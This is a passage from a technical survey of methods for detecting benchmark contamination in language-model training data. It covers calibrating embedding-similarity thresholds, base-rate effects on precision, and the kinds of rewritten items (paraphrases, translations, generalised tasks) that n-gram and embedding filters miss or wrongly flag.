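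The right threshold also depends on the subject. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities between questions within MMLU subjects and found large differences between subjects. A threshold of 0.8 may work well for abstract algebra, but it misses many reworded sociology questions because they score lower. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch them, but it would also flag many unrelated algebra questions.

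A likely reason is that algebra questions resemble one another. Many ask, in nearly the same words, whether two statements about groups are true. Sociology questions cover more varied topics, so two chosen at random have less in common.

One solution is to set a threshold for each subject. Another is to rank the matches for each benchmark item separately, as Spiesberger and colleagues did by taking the top 0.1%. The cut-off then rises automatically for an algebra question, because many other texts also score high. As with any top-k search, the drawback is that every item has a top 0.1%, whether or not it contains a duplicate.

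### What a score means

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how often pairs with a given score are duplicates. For each benchmark item, they sampled 100 pairs from the top 0.1% of matches in each dataset and had an LLM judge label them. They divided 128,408 labelled pairs into 30 score bands and calculated the share of duplicates in each band.

Less than 1% of the pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and was between 60% and 85% above 0.8. The researchers suggest a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6.

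This curve is more useful than a single threshold because it shows what share of pairs are duplicates at each score. Even above 0.8, between 15% and 40% of the pairs were not duplicates, so removing everything above that score would discard some legitimate data. The figures for the highest scores are the least certain because few pairs scored that high.

Applying the curve to another search without checking it would be a mistake. The curve describes one embedding model and probably one benchmark, MBPP. Taking 100 pairs for each of MBPP's 257 test tasks in each of five datasets would give 128,500 pairs, almost exactly the number in the curve. The curve also leaves out everything below the top 0.1%.

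### The base-rate problem

Spiesberger and colleagues estimate 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts from the MBPP search, where 40% of the pairs in the top 0.1% were duplicates (0.1% of 10,000 is 10, and 40% of 10 is 4). With duplicates this rare, even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

The same test looks excellent when duplicates are common. The figures below are for a threshold that catches 90% of duplicates and wrongly flags 1% of other texts:

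| Duplicates per 10,000 texts | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 100 | 3.5% |

The first row matters because researchers often test methods on balanced sets. Yang and colleagues used 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs, and several embedding searches had F1 scores above 0.98. Those scores show that embeddings can distinguish a paraphrase from a random question, but they are of very little use for estimating how many flags would be right in a real corpus.

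With 4 duplicates per 10,000 texts, the threshold can reach 50% precision only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1 text in 2,800. For 90% precision, the limit is 1 in 25,000. No published threshold comes with evidence of a false-positive rate that low. Wrongly flagging even 1% of 350 million texts would produce 3.5 million false alarms for every benchmark item.

The true rate could also be much lower than 4 in 10,000. An appendix to the same paper reports tens to one hundred duplicates per MBPP task in the entire search. At one hundred in 350 million, or about 1 in 3.5 million, only about 1 flag in 40,000 would be correct. The paper does not reconcile the two figures, but the lower one may include only duplicates that the judge confirmed, since the judge read at most a few hundred matches per task.

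Using embeddings to make a shortlist avoids most of this problem. In the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP, 4,000 out of every 10,000 texts are duplicates instead of 4, so duplicates are much easier to pick out with a second test. The second test has to be of a different kind, such as an LLM judge or a human reader, because the shortlisted texts all have embeddings similar to those of the benchmark items.

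### The same threshold on two sets of data

Xin's experiment shows how much precision can vary even with one embedding model and one subject. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems. Xin set aside 146 of them, which came from three training sets and a group of benchmark questions that did not appear in the rest, and used the other 448 for calibration. The plan was to pick the lowest of five thresholds that reached a precision of 90% on the calibration pairs, counting every uncertain label as wrong. None of them did. (The table leaves uncertain labels out.)

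| Threshold | Precision, calibration | Recall, calibration | Precision, held-out | Recall, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5% | 100% | 16% | 99% |
| 0.85 | 11% | 92% | 28% | 97% |
| 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 67% | 88% |
| 0.95 | 21% | 39% | 82% | 63% |
| 0.98 | 21% | 32% | 70% | 30% |

At a threshold of 0.90, precision was three times as high on the held-out pairs as on the calibration pairs, partly because contamination was more common in the held-out data. By Xin's weighted counts, about 11% of the held-out candidate pairs were contaminated, compared with about 4% of the calibration pairs.

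These results make embeddings look worse than they were, because each rule flagged a pair if it passed either the embedding threshold or a separate test for shared wording. On the calibration data, the wording test alone produced 285 false positives (in weighted counts), and there were only 235 contaminated pairs. Precision therefore couldn't exceed about 45% at any threshold.

Subtracting the wording test's matches shows more clearly what the embeddings contributed. At a threshold of 0.95, they added 31 correct matches and 63 wrong ones on the calibration data, but 139 correct and 5 wrong on the held-out data. A developer who had seen only the held-out result would have concluded that 0.95 was safe.

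### Calibrating a threshold

Since published thresholds don't transfer well, anyone running an embedding search should set their own, using pairs that they have labelled by hand:

1. Fix the embedding model, the chunk size and the choice of question or answer text. Changing any of these changes the scores, and then the calibration has to start again.
2. Write down what counts as a duplicate before looking at any pairs. Xin's reviewers had six labels, with separate ones for a reworded problem and for the same template with different numbers.
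3. Divide the candidate pairs into score bands and draw a sample from each band, separately for each benchmark or subject. A simple random sample would contain almost no duplicates.
4. Have two people label the pairs without seeing the scores, then settle the disagreements. Xin's reviewers agreed on 89.4% of pairs at first, so some cases will be debatable however careful the labelling is.
5. Multiply the share of duplicates in each band by the number of pairs in that band, and use the totals to estimate precision and recall at each threshold.
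6. Choose the threshold by a rule set in advance. If the program will delete matches automatically, the rule should demand high precision. If somebody will check the matches, it should demand high recall, as Di and colleagues did with their lower threshold.
7. Test the choice on labelled pairs that played no part in it. These should involve different benchmark items and, if possible, different training sets.

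Here is how step 5 works with invented numbers, for a search whose developers labelled 50 pairs in each band:

| Score band | Pairs in band | Duplicates among 50 labelled | Estimated duplicates in band | Precision with threshold at bottom of band | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 200 | 36 | 144 | 72% | 6% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1,000 | 25 | 500 | 54% | 26% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 5,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 27% | 67% |
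| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40,000 | 1 | 800 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 300,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.6 looks reasonable for a search that ends with an LLM judge. It finds two-thirds of the duplicates and leaves the judge 6,200 pairs to check, compared with 46,200 at 0.5.

However, the recall figures are uncertain. The estimate of 800 duplicates between 0.5 and 0.6 comes from finding one duplicate in a sample of 50 pairs. The true number in that band could be from about 20 to about 4,300, so the recall at 0.6 could be from 99% down to 28%. The lowest band is even less certain, because finding no duplicates among 50 pairs is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%, or 18,000 duplicates in a band of 300,000. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go into the large, low-scoring bands, where each labelled pair represents hundreds or thousands of others.

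## Rewritten items that the searches miss

Some rewritings lower a similarity score so much that no usable threshold would catch them. The table shows how different changes to the MATH question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" affect edit distance. The paraphrase comes from MATH's training set, and the other texts are invented. The similarity formula is the same as in the Janet's ducks example.

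| Relation to the MATH question | Text | Word edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general task | "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of k?" | 1 | 0.89 |
| Different task | "How many different positive integers are factors of 24?" | 3 | 0.67 |
| Paraphrase | "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" | 5 | 0.44 |
| Spanish translation | "¿Cuántos enteros positivos de tres dígitos son múltiplos de 11?" | 9 | 0.10 |
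| Same calculation in a different story | "Lockers 100 to 999 line a corridor. If 11 divides a locker's number, it is red. How many lockers are red?" | 20 | 0.05 |

A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase also flags the question about factors of 24. The translation has only "11" in common with the original. The locker problem shares "How", "many", "are" and "11" with the original, but in a different order, and it is more than twice as long. Cosine similarity depends on the embedding model, so experiments are needed to show how it responds to rewriting.

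### Paraphrase

Replacing a word with a synonym or moving a phrase increases the edit distance. The cosine similarity of the embeddings usually changes much less, because the meaning stays the same.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested whether these searches detect rewritten questions from three MMLU subjects. For each subject, they made 100 pairs of an original question and its rephrased version, and 100 random pairs. They repeated the test with Chinese translations instead of English paraphrases, keeping the embedding threshold at 0.5.

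They reported F1 scores, from which it is possible to work out how many rewritten questions each test caught:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

For example, the English embedding model had an F1 score of 0.990 on exact copies of the algebra questions. If it caught all 100 copies, it must also have raised two false alarms. If it raised the same two false alarms on the Chinese translations, its score of 0.179 there means it caught 10 of the 100. The table gives each F1 score with the number caught out of 100 in brackets.

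| Test | Subject | English paraphrases | Chinese translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | All three | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| English embedding model (multi-qa-MiniLM) | Abstract algebra | 0.985 (99) | 0.179 (10) |
| | Sociology | 0.985 (98) | 0.020 (1) |
| | US history | 0.805 (70) | 0 (0) |
| Multilingual embedding model | Abstract algebra | 0.934 (99) | 0.939 (100) |
| | Sociology | 0.985 (97) | 1 (100) |
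| | US history | 0.111 (6) | 0.985 (99) |

The zeros for 10-gram overlap show that it is easy to write paraphrases that evade the filter, but not how many ordinary paraphrases would. This is because the researchers' procedure has a language model rephrase each question, checks the result with a detector such as n-gram overlap, and tries again if the detector flags it. They also changed the format of large numbers and replaced abbreviations with full terms to avoid accidental matches.

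The multilingual model missed 94 of the English paraphrases of US history questions, even though it matched 99 questions with their Chinese translations. This odd result may come from an error in the experiment.

NVIDIA ran a larger test for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its report on two language models. It took every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and altered each one in 13 ways, at four strengths. The changes ranged from typing errors and cropping to paraphrase, translation and generalisation. For comparison, NVIDIA added unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. The n-gram and embedding thresholds were high enough that neither test flagged any of these. The table shows how much of the altered text each test found on its own.

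| Test | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram overlap of at least 0.5 | 26.3% | About a quarter |
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 61.2% | 47.4% |
| LLM judge | 87.5% | 79.1% |

The n-gram test detected little besides copies and texts with small surface changes. The developers found 97% of the Terminal-Bench paraphrases and 93% of the GPQA ones by combining all three tests. Paraphrase is therefore a serious problem for filters based on wording, but a fairly small one for a search that also uses embeddings and a judge.

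### Translation into another language

Translating a test item replaces nearly every word, so the edit distance between the two versions is close to its maximum. Only numbers, formulas and some names stay the same. A problem that is mostly formulas may still share a long run of symbols with its translation, but a history question will not.

The cosine similarity between a test item and its translation depends on which languages the embedding model was trained on. In Yang and colleagues' trial, the English model detected 11 of the 300 translations and the multilingual model detected 299.

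A multilingual model is not always enough, however. NVIDIA's developers used one, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, but the LLM judge caught nearly all of the translations they found. The difference probably comes from the thresholds. Yang and colleagues only had to separate translations from random pairs, so a threshold of 0.5 was enough. NVIDIA's threshold of 0.85 had to exclude unrelated questions from the same field, and most translations evidently scored below it.

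The judge can't fully make up for this, because NVIDIA's pipeline sends it only pairs with an embedding similarity of at least 0.75 or an n-gram overlap of at least 0.5. A translation that scores below both thresholds stays in the training data. Even with all three tests combined, the developers found only 79% of the translated GPQA questions, compared with 95% for Terminal-Bench. They attribute the generally lower results on GPQA to its short questions, which contain less distinctive text.

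Translated items appear in real training data. NVIDIA's pipeline found Chinese versions of several problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Some also had a different quantity to solve for, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The pipeline also found versions in several languages of a puzzle about travelling a short distance, some with 50 metres instead of 500.

Translated copies matter even if nobody tests the model in that language. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* trained four models on Arabic versions of MMLU's test questions, and all four scored higher on the English originals.

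Contamination can also spread from English to other languages, which often have few benchmarks. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a survey of multilingual benchmarks, counts each language in each dataset as one entry and finds that 56% of entries rely on translated content. It also finds that 36% of languages appear in only one dataset. If a model has trained on the English original of that dataset, its score in the other language may be inflated too.

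Developers who translate training data themselves can avoid part of the problem by filtering it first. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a project that translated a large training corpus into 36 languages, compares the source documents with benchmarks using n-grams of 8 to 13 words. This removes copies that would be unrecognisable after translation, but not items that somebody else had already translated or paraphrased.

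### Another programming language

Translating a program into another language changes its keywords, punctuation and library functions, and often its variable names. For example, MBPP's Python function for the volume of a sphere has a duplicate in C, "VolSphere", and the longest piece of text the two share is "(4/3) *". Even that piece means something different in C, which rounds 4/3 down to 1 because both numbers are integers. The C function therefore returns the wrong volume.

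Comparing syntax trees helps detect copied code whose variables have been renamed, but it doesn't help much when the code has been translated into another programming language. Each language's parser builds the tree and labels its nodes differently.

Yang and colleagues also tested rewritten HumanEval solutions, again with 200 pairs per language. The numbers in brackets are again how many rewritten items, out of 100, were caught, calculated from the F1 scores.

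| Test | Rewritten in Python | Translated into C | Translated into JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| CodeLlama embeddings, threshold 0.9 | 0.903 (88) | 0.438 (30) | 0.503 (36) |
| multi-qa-MiniLM embeddings, threshold 0.6 | 0.938 (91) | 0.774 (65) | 0.788 (67) |

Both embedding models caught most of the Python rewrites but missed at least a third of the translations. CodeLlama scored 0.438, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, because its threshold was too strict for translated code. Still, 30 of the 37 pairs it flagged were real duplicates.

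The researchers suggest that C was harder to detect than JavaScript because JavaScript is more like Python. But the difference was only six items for CodeLlama and two for multi-qa-MiniLM, which is weak evidence about the languages.

A rewritten program can also stay in the same language. Real code often contains dead code, or instructions that never run, and Yang and colleagues note that it helps rewritten items escape detection. Dead code increases the edit distance and changes the syntax tree without affecting the program's output. A compiler could remove much of it, but the filters they examined don't use one.

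### A more general task

A training exercise can cover a benchmark item without being equivalent to it. The two texts may look almost the same or completely different.

In one CodeForces problem from the benchmark, the solver must work out how many triangular pieces Bessie can cut from a polygon-shaped cake by joining corners she has already chosen. The Olmo 3 data contains the harder version, in which the solver can choose up to y more corners. The two problems are the same when y is 0. They share much of their wording, so edit distance has a reasonable chance of finding the pair.

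A similarity search has almost no chance of linking one MBPP task to the matching exercise in the Olmo 3 data. The MBPP task asks for the maximum difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. The Olmo 3 exercise asks for the largest sum of any unbroken run in a list of integers. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first task into the second. For example, "1001" becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, and the answer to both tasks is 2.

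Spiesberger and colleagues found this pair by embedding search, so its cosine similarity must have been high compared with most other texts. Similarity seems to fall as a task becomes more abstract, because the details that identify the original disappear. In NVIDIA's test, the n-gram, embedding and judge tests together found 74% of the generalised Terminal-Bench tasks and 65% of the generalised GPQA questions. Most of the misses were among the strongest generalisations. Some could no longer be traced to any particular question, but NVIDIA's developers still counted them as misses.

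Edit distance and cosine similarity are symmetric, so they give a pair of texts the same score whichever one is in the training data. An exercise on sorting lists of any length covers an item on sorting five numbers, but not the other way around. Only a judge or a human reader can tell which task covers the other.

### The same algorithm under a different story

The locker problem at the start of this section has the same solution as the MATH question, but a reader has to work out that both involve counting multiples of 11 between 100 and 999. An embedding model doesn't solve the problem, so its vector for the locker problem mostly reflects the lockers and corridor mentioned in the text.

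*Beyond the Surface* (2025), a paper on finding related programming problems, describes the same difficulty. In its example, two problems have different descriptions but both require binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. A third problem has the same background and vocabulary as the first but needs a different solution. Existing search models tend to pick the problem with similar wording.

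A new embedding model, trained on artificial problems that shared a solution but not a description, scored about five times as high as existing models on a standard ranking measure. Embeddings can therefore reflect a shared solution better than they usually do, but only if the model is trained for that purpose.

*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 30,000 olympiad problems, gives a similar example from mathematics. Solving x² + y² = 1 is equivalent to solving √(a² + b²) = 1, but search models often rank x + y = 1 as closer to the first equation because it looks more like it.

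It is debatable whether every pair with the same algorithm should count as contamination. Wen and colleagues distinguish strictly equivalent problems from those that share only an idea or a proof strategy. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if it supplies the insight needed for the benchmark problem, but not if the two merely share a common technique. Wen and colleagues would probably classify some of these duplicates as sharing only an idea or a proof strategy.

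### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often these rewritings occur in real training data. After finding duplicates for 100% of MBPP's test tasks and 76% of the CodeForces problems, they had a language model sort all 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs, by type:

| Type of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
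| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite version of the same task | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same algorithm, different problem statement | 63.2% | 42.9% |

For both benchmarks, the largest group consists of problems with the same algorithm but a different problem statement. Not counting this group as contamination would lower the CodeForces figure from 76%.

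The researchers also ran published filters and several standard methods on the confirmed pairs. MinHash, in the table below, quickly estimates how much text two documents share. Code-clone detection looks for copied code, including copies with renamed variables.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
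| Olmo 3's method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Anthropic's method for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | Not run | 0.21% |
| UniXcoder embeddings, threshold 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Even together, the filters removed only 125 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, fewer than the number of pairs classed as nearly word for word. The rates for MBPP are lower still, partly because its tasks are short. The task "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" has ten words, so the question alone can't contain a 13-gram.

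The main limitation of this evidence is that the researchers found the pairs by embedding search. They checked only texts among the top 100 matches for a benchmark item or in the top 0.1%. Duplicates with lower cosine similarity could not be included, so the results can't show how many duplicates embedding search misses. Translations, for example, make up only 1% to 2% of the pairs, perhaps because they are rare in the Olmo 3 data or because the embedding model ranked most of them too low.

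The selection also puts filters based on wording at a disadvantage. A benchmark question copied into a long web page can be easy to find with n-grams but hard to find by embedding, so such copies are probably underrepresented among the confirmed pairs. The Olmo team had also already filtered some of the data with n-grams, which would have removed some of the easiest matches.

### Tests on pairs chosen without embeddings

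Measuring what embedding search misses requires pairs chosen without using embedding search. NVIDIA's test qualifies because its developers made the pairs by altering benchmark questions. A test on mathematical statements is more relevant to the Olmo 3 search because it includes the same embedding model, llama-embed-nemotron-8B.

In *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) collected 270 pairs of equivalent statements from different areas of mathematics. One pair defines the identity map, which leaves everything unchanged, first using sets and then using category theory, a more abstract field. A language model wrote the pairs, and the researchers edited them to make the wording less similar.

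They embedded all 540 statements and checked how often each statement's partner was among its closest matches:

| Embedding model | Partner is the closest match | Partner is in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0% | 78.1% |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8B | 2.8% | 31.7% |

The best existing model ranked a statement's equivalent first only a quarter of the time. The statements mostly clustered by field, so a statement about vector spaces was closer to other statements about vector spaces than to its equivalent in module theory. Additional training on formal and informal versions of the same theorems raised the best result to only 28.9%.

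The model used in the Olmo 3 search did worst by far. For more than two-thirds of the statements, it failed to rank the partner in the top 20, even though it had only 540 statements to search. The Olmo 3 search covered about 350 million texts, so duplicates with very different terminology could easily have fallen outside the top 100.

Ye and colleagues deliberately made their pairs hard to match, and most rewritten benchmark items keep more of the original vocabulary, so this result doesn't mean that the model misses two-thirds of all duplicates. On a separate task, finding duplicate questions from the forum MathOverflow, the model scored 0.730 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best model scored 0.859.

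### Results by type of rewriting

The counts from Yang and colleagues in this table are the ones worked out from their F1 scores.

| Rewriting | Edit distance and n-gram overlap | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Usually miss it. 10-gram overlap caught 0 of Yang and colleagues' 300 MMLU paraphrases, which they had written to evade such filters. | Usually finds it. The English model caught 267 of the 300. |
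| Translation | Miss it unless long formulas or names survive. | An English model misses it (11 of 300 caught). A multilingual model caught 299 at a threshold of 0.5, but one in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* missed most translations at 0.85. |
| Another programming language | Miss it. 10-gram overlap caught 0 of 200 translated programs. | Finds some. The two models caught 30 and 65 of 100 programs in C, and 36 and 67 of 100 in JavaScript. |
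| More general task | Can find it if the wording hardly changes. | Finds some, but fewer as the task becomes more abstract. |
| Same algorithm, different story | Miss it. | Finds some. This type makes up 63% of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found, but nobody knows how many the search missed. |

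## Similar items that are flagged wrongly

A search can also wrongly flag a training text that is close to a benchmark item in wording or topic but doesn't help a model answer it. Because of these false positives, a developer who deletes every flagged text loses useful training data, and a researcher who counts the flags overestimates contamination.

### Shared answer options and templates

Yang and colleagues give an example from MMLU's group theory questions. Each question asks whether two statements are true:

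| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | Any group whose order is the square of a prime is Abelian | Every group of order 42 has a normal subgroup of order 7 |
| Statement 2 | A Sylow p-subgroup is normal exactly when it is the only one | Every group of order 42 has a normal subgroup of order 8 |
| Correct option | True, True | True, False |

The two questions test different algebraic facts and have different answers, but both list the same four options in the same order, from "True, True" to "False, True". With the letters A to D, the options form a run of 12 identical words, so a 10-gram filter flags the pair.

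The F1 scores for exact copies of the questions show how often this happens. If each test caught all 100 copies, it wrongly flagged this many of the 100 random pairs:

| Test | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 16 | 0 | 45 |
| English embedding model | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Multilingual embedding model | 13 | 0 | 2 |

N-gram overlap, which has a reputation for missing contamination, also raised the most false alarms in two of these three subjects. Stock phrases that introduce a quoted document may explain why it raised so many in US history.

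Removing the answer options before the comparison fixes the group theory pair, but it doesn't help when the question itself follows a template. Each ZebraLogic puzzle gives a list of clues that determines, for example, who lives in which house and owns which pet. Spiesberger and colleagues found that, apart from real duplicates, most of the training texts closest to these puzzles were far easier puzzles of the same type. These share the benchmark's format and much of its vocabulary, but solving a small puzzle doesn't provide the solution to a large one. Questions from a narrow subject such as abstract algebra cause the same problem.

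### Why small changes barely affect an embedding

Changing a number or inserting "not" can reverse the answer to a question while leaving its embedding almost where it was. A simplified model helps explain this. Suppose that every word has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and that a text's embedding is the sum of its words' vectors. Replacing one word in a text of n different words then gives

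cosine similarity = (n − 1) ÷ n

This is 0.8 for a five-word question and 0.98 for a text of 52 words, the length of the Janet problem. Swapping two words has no effect, because the sum stays the same.

Real embedding models process each word in context, so word order affects the result. But they compress the whole text into one vector, and their training does little to preserve small differences. When the unrelated texts used in training are on different topics, the model can distinguish them from related texts by topic alone.

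### Numbers

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions. Each question came with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model passed if it placed the correct answer closer to the question than the incorrect one.

The average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers repeated the test with 18 number formats, and accuracy ranged from 50% for four-digit integers to 62% for decimals such as 0.8. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older types averaged 51%. Deng and colleagues think accuracy is low mainly because training focuses on the meaning of whole sentences or paragraphs.

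This task is harder than a contamination search because the model has to reflect that 20 is more than 15, whereas a search only needs the score to drop when a number changes. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the search problem, in which 24 models embedded 50 random integers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. For 19 of the models, similarity was more closely related to edit distance, in characters or tokens, than to the actual difference between the numbers.

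The table shows rank correlations for three of the models. A correlation of 100 means two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Embedding model | Correlation with character edit distance | Correlation with numerical closeness |
|---|---|---|
| embeddinggemma-300m | 51.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 47.6 | 11.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 27.7 | 26.1 |

Xin and NVIDIA both used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to look for contamination. In a separate test on measurements, this model and all-mpnet-base-v2 both rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. The Qwen model also gave "nine liters" and "9 liters" a fairly low similarity. Changing a number may therefore lower similarity less than writing the same number as a word, so for numbers, an embedding search can partly repeat the weakness of edit distance that it is supposed to avoid.

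Weighting some embedding coordinates more than others barely helped. Opitz and Michail trained a simple formula to predict the distance between measurements from the differences between their embeddings, and the average correlation with the true distances rose from 33 to 36.

### Negation and word order

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then compared the original first sentence with its negation and with the second sentence of the pair.

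The negated versions scored between 0.6 and 1 for similarity to the original in all the recent models tested. When people had rated the paired sentence below 0.2, the negation scored higher than that sentence in 99% of cases. That is understandable, since the negation is at least about the same thing. The result for paired sentences rated above 0.8, which are close paraphrases, is more worrying because the negation still scored higher in about 23% of cases.

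One of Cao's examples pairs the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity".

| Embedding model | Similarity to paraphrase | Similarity to negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.9, six of the nine models in the full comparison would flag the negation and miss the paraphrase. No threshold gives the right result for both, as with edit distance in the Janet's ducks example.

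The effect can be stronger in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word sentence about university grants and a near-copy that adds only "very well". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is one example from one embedding model, but length also matters in larger experiments.

Testing sensitivity to word order requires pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) generates them by converting a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, editing the graph and turning it back into text. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". Two of the five words change, so the edit-distance similarity is 0.6. "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" keeps the original meaning but is eight word edits away, so its similarity is 0.

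In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) extended this method to more than 275 languages. They gave each of 14 embedding models a sentence in another language, its English translation and an altered version of that translation, and counted how often the correct translation was closer to the original sentence. Negation was the easiest change to detect. Swapping who did what, replacing a word with its opposite and replacing a word with a broader term (such as "penguin" with "bird") were harder. Accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs in which one sentence had changed than for single sentences.

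This is consistent with Cao's results. In the translation test, the correct version only has to score slightly higher than the altered one. A threshold search needs a gap wide enough to separate paraphrases from negations, and Cao found that their scores often overlap.

Training models to reject near misses may help. LaBSE, which was trained this way to match translations, was at or near the top in the translation test and came second of 24 in Opitz and Michail's measurement test. Cao also improved the handling of negation by giving more weight to the coordinates that respond to it. So the embeddings contain some of this information, but ordinary cosine similarity gives it little weight.

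Flagging a negated text is sometimes correct, however. If a training text states whether every group of order 42 has a normal subgroup of order 7, a model trained on it can work out the answer to the negated question. Spiesberger and colleagues count opposite versions of the same programming task as duplicates for a similar reason.

### Training on similar texts that are not duplicates

Wrongly flagging similar texts would hardly matter if they raised benchmark scores as much as duplicates do. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether they do by further training Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts in its training data that were closest to the benchmark items. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors. The last column gives the change in percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval calculated from those errors.

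| Benchmark | Source of similar texts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Instruction data | 66.0 ± 3.0 | 68.6 ± 2.1 | +2.6 (−5 to +10) |
| MuSR | Reinforcement learning data | 66.0 ± 3.0 | 65.3 ± 2.1 | −0.7 (−8 to +6) |
| MBPP | Instruction data | 46.4 ± 3.4 | 48.8 ± 3.5 | +2.4 (−7 to +12) |
| ZebraLogic | Instruction data | 36.9 ± 1.5 | 22.9 ± 1.3 | −14.0 (−18 to −10) |

The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two results' squared standard errors. For MBPP, that is √(3.4² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points, and the interval extends 1.96 times that amount in each direction. These intervals treat the two results as independent. Comparing the same questions before and after training would probably narrow them, while differences between training runs would widen them. The standard errors of 2.1 for MuSR look too small, since the paper's formula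 gives about 3 for 250 problems.

The researchers conclude that topical similarity alone doesn't explain the gains from duplicates. The strongest evidence is from MuSR, where training on duplicates raised the score by about 20 points, far outside both intervals. But the closest texts to MuSR only reached a cosine similarity of about 0.4, so the result is weak evidence about texts similar enough to cause a false positive. The duplicates also came with reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. If the similar texts kept their original answers, this could account for part of the difference.

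For MBPP, the standard errors are too large to show whether training on similar texts raises accuracy. Training on reworded duplicates of half the tasks raised accuracy by 8.7 points on that half and 7.2 on the other. The interval for similar texts runs from −7 to +12 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one as large as that of the duplicates.

ZebraLogic shows the only clear change, a drop of 14 points, or about seven standard errors. Training on easy puzzles may have taught the model short solutions that fail on larger ones, or it may have weakened the model's memory of ZebraLogic items already in its training data. Nothing suggests that these similar texts inflated the score, so counting them as contamination would be a mistake.

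### When only the numbers differ

Researchers disagree about whether a problem with new numbers is a false positive at all. The age riddles that Yang and colleagues found in GSM8K are an example:

| | Test item | Training item |
|---|---|---|
| Person and current age | Emil, 19 | Diane, 16 |
| Future age | 24 | 30 |
| At that age | Half as old as his dad, twice as old as his brother | Half as old as Alex, twice as old as Allison |
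| Question | Sum of the other two ages now | Sum of the other two ages now |
| Answer | 50 | 47 |

In five years, when Emil is 24, his father will be 48 and his brother 12, so they are now 43 and 7. The same method works for Diane, and the formula for both answers is half the future age plus twice the current age.

Yang and colleagues leave the question open, but they worry that models trained on such pairs tend to memorise solutions and may do poorly on problems that don't fit the pattern. The benchmark score would then overstate the models' mathematical ability.

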